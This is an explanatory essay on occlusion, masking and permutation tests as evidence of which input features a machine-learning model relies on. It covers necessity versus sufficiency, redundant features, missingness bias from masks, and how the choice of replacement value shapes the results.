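# Occlusion and masking as evidence about what an AI model relies on

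## How occlusion works and what a change in output shows

Occlusion is a method for finding out which parts of an input affect a machine-learning model's output. A tester covers or replaces one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The method became known through image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and researchers now also apply it to text, tables and time series. For text, it is mostly called masking or erasure. Anyone who can submit inputs and read outputs can use the method, even without access to the model's internals.

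A neural network computes its output from learned numbers called weights, often billions of them, and reading the weights rarely explains why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog". An easier alternative is to remove parts of the input and see how the output changes, and much of the work on explaining models relies on this approach. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that remove features, which are parts of the input that a tester can remove or change as a unit. Each method is defined by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it condenses the results into a score. Occlusion, among the simplest of these methods, replaces one feature at a time with a blank value and examines how the prediction changes.

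Covert and colleagues also trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". Under this method, if two cases differ in only one circumstance and an effect appears in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. Most problems with occlusion arise because it is hard to change only one circumstance.

### The procedure, with a small example

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for the label "dog". The tester first chooses which output to measure. The probability of the predicted label is the usual choice, but the probability of the correct label, or the raw score that the model computes before turning it into a probability, would also do. The choice matters because a large change in the raw score can barely change the probability. In a two-way classifier, for example, a fall in the raw score from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.9997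 to 0.993.

Next the tester divides the input into features. For a photograph these are usually square patches, for a text words or sentences, for a table its columns. Here there are four, the quarters of the picture. The tester then paints one quarter grey, runs the same model with the same weights, and writes down the new score. The quantity of interest is the drop:

drop for a feature = (score on the intact input) − (score with that feature replaced)

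The tester restores the quarter and repeats the operation with the next one. Four features need five runs, counting the intact picture.

| Masked region | Score for "dog" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| 1, upper left | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 2, upper right | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3, lower left | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 4, lower right | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The conclusion that the model relies on region 2 is roughly right, though much of what follows qualifies it. The table does not show that the model ignores region 4.

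The drops also do not divide the score into shares. They add up to 0.61, but they need not add up to 0.90 or any other total, so it would be a mistake to call region 2 "61% of the decision". Some other methods do guarantee that their scores add up to the difference between the prediction on the real input and the prediction on a chosen reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness and list it among the axioms that separate one family of methods from another.

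The choice of grid also affects what occlusion can show. Region 2 is a quarter of the photograph and may contain the dog's head, its collar and a piece of sofa. Smaller patches would locate the effect more precisely, but covering one removes little, and the neighbouring patches may carry enough of the same information to keep the score high.

### Where the method came from

The standard reference is Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They had trained an image classifier on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and wanted to know whether such a model finds the object in the picture or relies on the surroundings. They covered part of a test image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated the measurement. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional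 Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, so the recorded changes form a heat map over the picture.

In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, an image of a small dog with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply. "Pomeranian" remained the top label for most positions of the square, but the top label became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model localises objects. The published maps cover only three images, so they show that a classifier can depend on the object but not how often it does.

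Researchers soon applied removal to text classifiers too. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-probability that sentiment classifiers gave to the correct label. In their best network, "masterpiece" had the highest average importance. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Such cases helped to find errors. Here, the model had learned that the word is an insult but did not account for the sentence using it as a compliment. Li and colleagues also trained a second system to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label.

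An occlusion map is one kind of attribution, a list with one score per feature. Three other kinds will come up often. A gradient map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel by how fast the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is its average effect when added to every possible subset of the other features.

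### Necessary features and sufficient sets

"The model relies on region 2" can mean at least two things. It can mean that region 2 is necessary, so removing only that region changes the output. It can also mean that region 2 is sufficient by itself, so the output stays the same when everything else is removed. The table above is evidence only about necessity.

Suppose the tester makes two more runs. The score is 0.80 with only region 2 visible and 0.10 with the whole picture grey. Region 2 is therefore nearly sufficient on its own, and removing it lowers the score sharply. But the score without region 2, 0.35, is still well above 0.10, so the other three quarters of the picture also carry some evidence.

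*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this precise. The tester picks a tolerance, ε. A set of features is ε-sufficient if keeping the set and randomising the rest leaves the average prediction within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if randomising the set brings the average prediction within ε of the baseline, which is the prediction with nothing known. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "necessary", because the output must move close to the baseline rather than just change. If the grey picture serves as the baseline and ε is 0.15, region 2 is sufficient (0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10) but not necessary (0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25). A sufficient set is not necessary whenever the rest of the input also contains important features, as it often does in real images and texts.

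*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* remedies this by searching for a small set that is both nearly sufficient and nearly necessary. It minimises α times the sufficiency gap plus (1 − α) times the necessity gap, where α lies between 0 and 1. If the minimum is ε, the set is ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary. The analyst still has to decide which property matters more, but makes that decision explicit by choosing α.

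For text, the two standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. An explanation method highlights some words, called the rationale. The scores are:

comprehensiveness = (confidence on the full text) − (confidence with the rationale removed)

sufficiency = (confidence on the full text) − (confidence on the rationale alone)

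Confidence means the probability of the label that the model predicted from the full text. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words should lower confidence, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should lower it little. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a large score means that the rationale is insufficient. In the four-region example, highlighting region 2 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.10.

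Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model gave its prediction a higher probability after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if those words were the basis of the prediction. Negative sufficiency means that the model gave its prediction a higher probability when it saw only the rationale than when it saw the full text. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the words that LIME picked out had an average sufficiency of −0.079.

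Many methods rate every word on a scale instead of selecting some, so researchers have to choose how many of the top-rated words to use. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, or average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They offer the two scores as simple measures of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and say that the best way to measure faithfulness remains an open question.

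When the claim covers many inputs, necessity and sufficiency become probabilities, and papers define them differently. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance of the outcome given that a factor is present, and the probability of necessity as the chance that the factor is present given the outcome. It likens the pair to precision and recall. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which deals with time series, defines both by intervention. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the prediction changes when only the unselected parts of the series remain, counting only cases where the selected parts alone preserve the prediction.

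A feature can have a high probability of necessity under the 2021 definition even if removing it would not change the output. Suppose every wolf in a photo collection stands in snow, and a classifier looks only at the ears. If the probabilities are calculated over the photographs as collected, snow is present whenever the output is "wolf", so its probability of necessity is 1. Yet painting out the snow would not change the output. A report that a feature has "necessity 0.9" should therefore state the definition next to the number.

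### Why a single removal misleads

Suppose a model uses two yes/no features, both present in the input, and outputs 1 or 0. Under an "either" rule, it outputs 1 if at least one feature is present. Under an "and" rule, it outputs 1 only if both are.

| Rule | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| And | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the "either" rule, removing just one feature doesn't change the output, so a tester who only removes features one at a time will report that the model uses neither. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Under the "and" rule, removing just one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two drops sum to 2 even though the output can fall by only 1. In the terms of the previous section, each feature is sufficient but not necessary under "either", and necessary but not sufficient under "and".

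When either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, occluding them one at a time gives each a score of zero, even though the model relies on them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example built from ordinary network parts. The output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient there is also zero, because a tiny change to either input has no effect. Agreement between a gradient map and an occlusion map is therefore weak confirmation, because redundancy causes the same error in both.

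Real rules mix the two patterns. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with three yes/no features that outputs 1 when 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three present, the sum is 0.6, and removing x₁ lowers it to 0.2 and flips the output. Removing only x₂ or only x₃ leaves exactly 0.5, so the output stays at 1, but removing both leaves 0.4 and flips it. The model therefore outputs 1 when x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃ are present, and not otherwise.

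Mothilal and colleagues describe this with terms from the philosophy of causation. The first feature, x₁, is a but-for cause because the output would have been different without it. The other two are actual causes in a weaker sense, since each changes the output in some setting of the remaining features, as x₂ does when x₃ is absent. Occluding one feature at a time detects only but-for causes.

Features are often only partly redundant, and removing one then causes a drop that is too small but not zero. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, includes a test with two equally noisy copies of one signal and six features of pure noise. Removing one feature at a time credited the two copies with only about half of what the model lost when both were removed. When the correlation between the copies was 0.20, single removal and the Shapley-style accounting gave the same answer. The methods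 also nearly tied on a real benchmark in which one variable dominates. Single removal is therefore a reasonable tool where features carry separate information, but the drops don't show whether they do.

The same pattern appears inside networks. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studies transformers trained to sort sequences. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Disabling components from one group one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1% each, while disabling the whole group reduced it by 43.8%. The paper interprets the gap as evidence of a redundant circuit whose components compensate for one another. That interpretation depends on the size of the group, because the losses from fourteen independent components at 3.1% each would add up to nearly the same total. The same arithmetic applies to removing input features.

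The drop of 0.00 for region 4 is consistent with several explanations. The model may ignore the region. Region 4 may show the dog's tail and region 3 its hind legs, and either may be enough to keep the score up. Region 4 may also contain something that counts for "dog" and something that counts against it, as "bonehead" counted against a good review, with the two effects cancelling. Or the region may have been grey pavement to begin with, so the grey paint changed almost nothing.

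Masking regions 3 and 4 together would test the second possibility. Masking every combination of regions would answer the question as fully as grey masks can, but the number of combinations grows from 16 with four features to more than a million with twenty.

A positive drop is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than people usually report. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that for one fixed, trained model, we know that replacing the features caused the drop. But calling a feature "important" compares the real input with an altered one, so the result depends partly on what replaced the feature. A different replacement can give a different number, and an odd-looking patch can disturb a model just by being there.

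Sarpong and Commey make a related point with the product x₁·x₂, an "and" rule in arithmetic form. A method called Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit when both inputs are 0 in the reference, but gives x₂ all the credit when only x₂ is 0 in the reference. Both results are correct for the reference used.

An occlusion test shows only how much the output changed under a particular replacement. For region 2, the full result is that painting the upper right quarter grey lowered this model's score for "dog" on this photograph from 0.90 to 0.35. This can be shortened to "the model relies on region 2" as long as the full statement is available to anyone who asks for it. Reliance in this sense is relative to the stated change and the stated set of inputs, which here is only one photograph.

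### What the model uses, what the data contain, and what reason the model had

People use occlusion maps to answer three questions, but the maps give direct evidence only about what the trained model uses. The tester changes an input, keeps the model's weights fixed and checks whether the output changes. A feature that the model never uses cannot cause a drop in the output.

Data can contain information that a model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values in two ways. When the calculation broke the statistical links between features, BMI received no credit, as expected for a feature the model doesn't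 use. When the calculation let known features inform the unknown ones, BMI received credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues defend both answers, each for a different kind of user. An applicant turned down by a bank's model needs to know what that model responds to. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model and wants credit spread over every gene that carries the signal. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) supports the biologist's use by showing that, as a model approaches the true relation between inputs and labels, scores of the second type converge on an account of how the information in the data relates to the outcome.

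Li and colleagues separated the two questions without using Shapley values. They fed several language-processing models GloVe vectors, a published set of 50 numbers per word, and set one number at a time to zero. Position 31 had the dominant effect in almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, position 26 became dominant. When they deleted both and retrained, importance spread across most of the other positions, and accuracy did not fall. Masking at test time showed that the original models depended on position 31, and retraining showed that the data held enough of the same information elsewhere for a new model to do without it.

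Occlusion helps least with explaining why a model relied on a feature, which is usually what a worried person wants to know. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against a decision. A drop in output shows that the model depends on the hidden feature, but not how the model interpreted it. Zeiler and Fergus give the example of a photograph of a car in which the most active feature map in the network's last convolutional layer responds to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's output is most sensitive to the wheel. Someone who looked only at the strongest internal response would have explained the classification by the lettering. The occlusion map correctly identifies the wheel, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the roundness, the tyre or the contact with the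 road.

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. They divide the probability of the model's response given the full prompt by its probability when that one token could have been anything in the vocabulary, then take the logarithm. A high score means that the token made the response much more likely. They state that the method does not attempt to describe a "model decision process", because it deals only with the statistics of text.

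Covering the pomeranian's face lowered the score, so the output depended on something in that patch. It might have been the muzzle, the texture of the fur, or a kind of collar common on pomeranians. The grey square hides all of these at once, so to tell them apart, the tester needs pictures in which they appear separately, such as a pomeranian without the collar and a terrier wearing it.

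## How masked inputs distort a model's predictions

The grey square over the pomeranian's face removed information from the picture but also added a flat grey shape with straight edges, which photographs of dogs rarely contain. The masked picture is therefore out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and some of the change in output may be a response to the square itself. When masking shifts predictions systematically, beyond what the lost information would explain, researchers call the shift missingness bias.

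Convolutional networks, the type of image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus studied, cannot skip a region, because they slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels and every pixel needs a value. Testers often fill the masked region with black because they expect inputs near zero to contribute little. A zero input adds nothing to a plain weighted sum, but a deep network also adds constants at its layers and has filters that respond to contrast between neighbouring pixels, so a black square on a pale wall produces a strong signal along all four sides. A picture full of black squares also contains evidence for "crossword puzzle" if the training photographs included crossword puzzles.

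### Black patches in photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They compared two classifiers of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. ViT-S cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a token that also records the patch's position. It then processes the tokens as a set of any size, so Jain and colleagues could remove patches by deleting their tokens. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black.

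When half of the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few categories unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread across the categories. In one example, the ResNet labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer labelled it a flatworm or a sea slug.

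A wrong label could mean that the black patches had covered the important parts, so Jain and colleagues also removed patches in order of salience, starting with those that a gradient map rated lowest, which tend to be background. The ResNet's predictions still changed quickly. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Jain and colleagues describe salience as a rough heuristic, so some of these patches may have affected the ResNet's original predictions. That could explain some of the changes, but not why the new labels were so often mazes and crosswords.

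Another experiment by Jain and colleagues is closer to how people use occlusion in practice. They masked the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether models that list every object in a scene changed their labels for the other objects. The labels changed more with the ResNet, where the people were painted black, than with the transformer, where their tokens were deleted. Someone who used the ResNet to find out whether the label "surfboard" depends on the surfer would partly be measuring the effect of the black paint.

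Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in three other convolutional architectures, and with average-coloured, randomly coloured and noisy patches. Very large patches and blurring both weakened it, although a blurred region still contains some of the original information.

Masking also distorts explanations of a model's predictions. LIME works from many masked copies of the picture, so it needs a mask colour. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For all 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of top-ranked patches by dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on either. Two random lists of 20 patches, out of the 196 in a picture, would score about 0.05. The ResNet's lists agreed little more than random lists do. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed the ResNet's predictions about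 as fast as removing random ones.

With deleted tokens, the transformer's LIME lists agreed perfectly, but only because there was no colour to vary, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The comparison also changes both the type of network and the way patches are removed. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues also ran the transformer with black patches. It showed much less distortion than the ResNet, and deleting tokens reduced the distortion further.

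### Brain scans, and a measure of the shift

Blacking out patches can distort a transformer's predictions too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumor" on a full scan and on a version showing only a subset of the relevant regions. When they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. An occlusion map made with such a model could mark irrelevant tissue as evidence for a tumour, because covering that tissue lowers the score for "tumor".

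Sridhar and colleagues, who also propose a correction to the model's outputs, measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

missingness bias = sum over classes of m × ln(m / c)

Here m is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to a class, and c is the share of clean inputs it assigns to that class. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the masked frequencies from the clean ones. It is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more.

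Suppose a model predicts "tumor" for half of the clean scans and "healthy" for the other half, and masking changes the split to 20% "tumor" and 80% "healthy". The bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A smaller shift, to 40% "tumor" and 60% "healthy", gives 0.02. If the model predicted "healthy" for every masked scan, the bias would be 0.69, the maximum for a model that starts at 50/50. Swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.22, so their order matters.

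For ImageNet, Jain and colleagues reported the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when predictions are spread evenly. When the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, the KL divergence equals ln K minus the entropy of the masked predictions.

The measure compares only the totals for each class, so it can miss distortion. If the clean predictions were split 50/50 and masking changed every "tumor" to "healthy" and every "healthy" to "tumor", the measure would be zero. It can also be high without any distortion. A good classifier should predict the most common class when the input is completely masked. If that class makes up 60% of the clean predictions, the measure is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. A high value is therefore most informative when the masked parts are irrelevant to the label, as in the scans where the tumor is still visible.

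Sridhar and colleagues also measured the bias in text and tables. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using that support made the bias worse on two of the three medical tables. One likely reason is that a model learns to handle missing values only if its training data contain them.

### Fragments of sentences

A tester can delete a word from a text and close the gap, but the remaining words may not form a sentence, and models can respond to fragments in strange ways. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, a procedure that deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same.

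One of the models Feng and colleagues tested answered questions by picking out a passage from a paragraph. They left the paragraph intact and reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still picked the correct passage, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions in this dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. But when people saw reduced questions, their score on this dataset fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%.

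Unlike the black patches, which changed the output too much, deleting words can change it too little, so an occlusion test can miss words that matter. In another example, a passage described where two American football teams had practised, and the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a person could not answer the question, but the model's confidence barely changed. A tester who deleted one word at a time would conclude that the model does not rely on the team's name. Feng and colleagues attribute the word's low score to a failure of the model rather than the test, because the model should have become less certain. But deleting the name doesn't show whether the model can use it. To find out, the tester would have to replace "Broncos" with "Panthers", the other team, and see whether the answer changes.

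Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training includes no nonsense inputs, so a model doesn't learn to lower its confidence on them. When they trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, accuracy barely changed, and the average length of the reduced questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Input reduction searches for fragments that preserve the prediction, so it shows that such fragments are easy to find, not that any random fragment would work.

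Current models can also miss a removal that looks natural. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, took photographs of ordinary objects and edited out one essential part from each, such as the handlebar of a bicycle. They asked nine vision-language models, which take both images and text, whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "no" for only 40% to 70% of the 452 edited pictures, compared with 98% for human annotators. On the unedited pictures, the models were right at least 94% of the time.

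If the answer doesn't change in this test, it did not depend on the pixels showing the part, but removing them may still have affected the model's internal activity. In the one model whose internal activity Luo and colleagues examined, a simple classifier trained on that activity distinguished edited from unedited pictures better than the model's own answers did. However, the classifier may have detected traces of the editing rather than the absence of the part.

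### Shuffled columns in tables

Permutation importance, a common test for tabular data, shuffles one column among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. Every shuffled value is real, unlike a black patch, but the shuffled rows can combine values that don't occur together. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a table with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

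Hooker and Mentch demonstrate the problem in a simulation with two features. The outcome depends only on the first, but the two are strongly correlated, so the data points lie along a diagonal band. Shuffling either column scatters the points over the whole square, including corners that held no data. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, must extrapolate there. Each tree's prediction in a corner comes from data at one end of the band or the other, so the forest's output there also varies with the second feature. The shuffling test then assigns importance to a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

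Hooker and Mentch also ran a larger simulation with ten features whose true weights were known. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, they looked more important in the random forests and neural networks than three others with the same weight, and often more important than one with a larger weight. Linear models kept the correct order because they extrapolate correctly when the true relation is linear. So the distortion needs both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch call very common.

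The effect can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predicted Boston house prices with a regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the zoning column, ZN, increased the average squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so guessing the average price for every house would have been far more accurate. Restricting the shuffling to plausible combinations reduced the increase to 0.72, while another restriction reduced it only to 54. A random forest trained on the same data was affected much less, probably because it averages training prices and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

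Part of the fall from 220 to 0.72 comes from a change in what is measured. Restricted shuffling measures what a column adds to the information in the others, and a correlated column adds less. In the ten-feature simulation, this definition lowers the correct score for each of the two correlated features from 0.167 to 0.033, although their weights stay the same. But the Boston data provide separate evidence of extrapolation. When the method calculated Shapley values for a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), it used combinations of feature values for which the regression predicted a price of about −1,000.

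### Whether this matters for a fixed model

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a fixed model, the replacement caused the drop, and that training on masked inputs would have produced a different model. They are not satisfied with the usual complaint about unfamiliar inputs, which is that nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the input caused the drop. On their view, the random forest does respond to the second feature in the empty corners, and the ResNet does respond to black squares.

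Hase and colleagues still object to using inputs unlike any the model has seen, because readers take the resulting scores to reflect what the model learned from data. But the training data don't determine how a model responds to such inputs. The response depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and on what they call the model prior, the tendencies a model has before it learns from the data. They call explanations based on these inputs "socially misaligned", an earlier term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

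One example is a classifier trained to judge single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the tester replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that never appears in the classifier's training data. The score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask token, and the training data does not determine the second output. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. "Superb" then scores 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, even if the two copies give the same output for every real word.

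Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on randomly masked copies of the texts as well as the originals. These classifiers were on average only 0.7 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the originals alone, but their masking scores were very different. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of the explanations found by random search fell from 56 to 32 points. Familiarity with masks clearly affects the scores. But by the researchers' own reasoning, a retrained classifier is a different model and may rely on different words.

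Importance scores can also change with the random seed used to train a model. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights, and finds that word importance rankings differ even between classifiers with identical predictions. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports large differences in importance scores between models trained with different seeds on data from four online courses. Changing the explanation method's seed made much less difference. Neither result shows that unfamiliar inputs cause these differences, since models trained with different seeds may also use different features on ordinary inputs.

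Hooker and Mentch come closer to separating the two. They trained 100 small neural networks on their two-feature problem and mapped how much the networks' predictions differed at each point. The disagreement grew sharply away from the data, as expected from Hase and colleagues' argument, though this is a toy problem.

The fixed-model reply is right about cause and effect, and sometimes that is all a tester needs. An engineer whose camera may get mud on the lens wants to know how the model responds to a dark blotch, whatever the reason. A claim that the model has learned to use a feature as evidence needs more support. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a malicious developer could exploit the gap between real and masked inputs to design a model that hides its use of race or gender from masking tests.

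### How to check a result for distortion

The simplest check is to mask other regions of the same size. In the four-region example, painting region 2 grey caused a drop of 0.55, while painting any other quarter grey caused a drop of at most 0.04, so a grey quarter alone is not enough to disrupt that model's prediction. If each of the other quarters had caused a drop of 0.40, most of the drop for region 2 could have come from the grey paint itself.

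Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, used this kind of control on two types of network and five image datasets, three of them medical. They divided each picture into 256 cells and masked either the 32 that their method had identified as most relevant to the task or 32 chosen at random. Masking the relevant cells reduced accuracy more than masking random ones in nine of the ten combinations of network and dataset. Achara and colleagues still call the tests "not conclusive", because masking can make the pictures unlike the training data.

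The random masks should match the original mask in shape as well as area. Scattered black cells look more like a crossword than a solid block does, so comparing the two would mix up the effect of location with the effect of pattern. Using many random masks also helps, because some will cover something important by chance.

A second check is to change the mask. If hiding region 2 causes a large drop whether the region is painted grey, black or white, or blurred, the colour of the paint is unlikely to be the explanation. If only black causes the drop, the black paint is the presumed cause until further tests show otherwise. Agreement between similar masks is weaker evidence, since solid squares of any colour have the same four edges, which could also cause the drop.

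The tester should also look at what the model predicts after masking. In the pomeranian picture, the new label "tennis ball" matched a ball that was still visible, whereas "crossword puzzle" would have suggested that the model was responding to the mask itself. For models that predict a quantity, an impossible value, such as the house price of −1,000, is a similar warning.

This last check is less useful with only two labels, because "healthy" is a sensible prediction when the mask covers the tumour and a sign of distortion only when the tumour is still visible. The tester therefore needs some masks that cover the tumour and some that cover only irrelevant tissue. If covering irrelevant tissue lowers the "tumour" score by 0.30 on average and covering the tumour lowers it by 0.50, hiding the tumour itself probably accounts for a drop closer to 0.20 than to 0.50.

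## Choosing what replaces the removed part

Removing a feature usually means putting something in its place, and the choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Most of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues catalogued replace the feature with zeros, default values, blur or values drawn from the data. A few instead train a separate model for each subset of features.

### Constant values, blur and noise

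A constant such as black, grey or the column average is trivial to compute, and another tester can repeat it exactly. Besides the distortion it causes, a test that uses a constant can't show that the model relies on a feature whose value is already close to that constant. For example, replacing a patient's age with the average age changes nothing if the patient is of average age.

The outline of a painted region can also reveal what was there. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME on a photograph that a classifier had labelled "band-aid", using eight constant fills, including black, the region's own average colour and the colours of its neighbours. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important region with any of them. Lindl and colleagues say that LIME struggles when the fill resembles the original colour or when the region's shape reveals its content.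 They think the classifier does use the band-aid because of a gradient map and their own method, which ranked it first. This example shows that changing the fill colour may not help, but a single photograph can't show how often that happens.

According to *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), researchers adopted blur because it keeps the altered picture closer to a real photograph. Blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse shape and colour, so a small drop after blurring suggests that the model did not need the detail, but is weak evidence about whether it used the region. Random noise hides more, but few photographs contain it. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists blurring among the edits that test reliance on texture, shape or context, but warns that such edits still tend to produce unrealistic pictures.

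### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five replacements for text.

| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Mask token | A special symbol in place of the word |
| Deletion | The remaining words with the gap closed |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word |
| Attention masking | The full text, with the model's access to the word switched off |
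| Averaging | Several versions in which another model has filled the gap with likely words |

Attention is the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different words. Attention masking switches it off for one word and leaves the others in their original positions, whereas deleting the word shifts those after it. Jain and colleagues did something similar when they dropped patch tokens from a vision transformer, because the remaining patches kept their original positions.

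For each of two tasks, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa, both text models. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it judges whether a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. All five methods removed the same share of the text, so the researchers took differences in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar each method's inputs were to the model.

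Mask tokens and attention masking did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa, and the margins on SST-2 fell in between. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Mask tokens probably did well because both models began their training by predicting masked words, so they had already seen the token.

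Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. The set-up may explain part of the gap. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, the other four methods used a majority vote over ten random maskings of each text, while averaging used only one because it is more than ten times slower. Ten maskings together leave far more of a text visible than one. The filler words also add evidence that wasn't in the visible text. If the filling model completes "the film was" with "terrible", a classifier that answers "negative" is responding sensibly to an ordinary sentence. The low accuracy is a reason for caution about averaging, but it doesn't show that its inputs were the least familiar.

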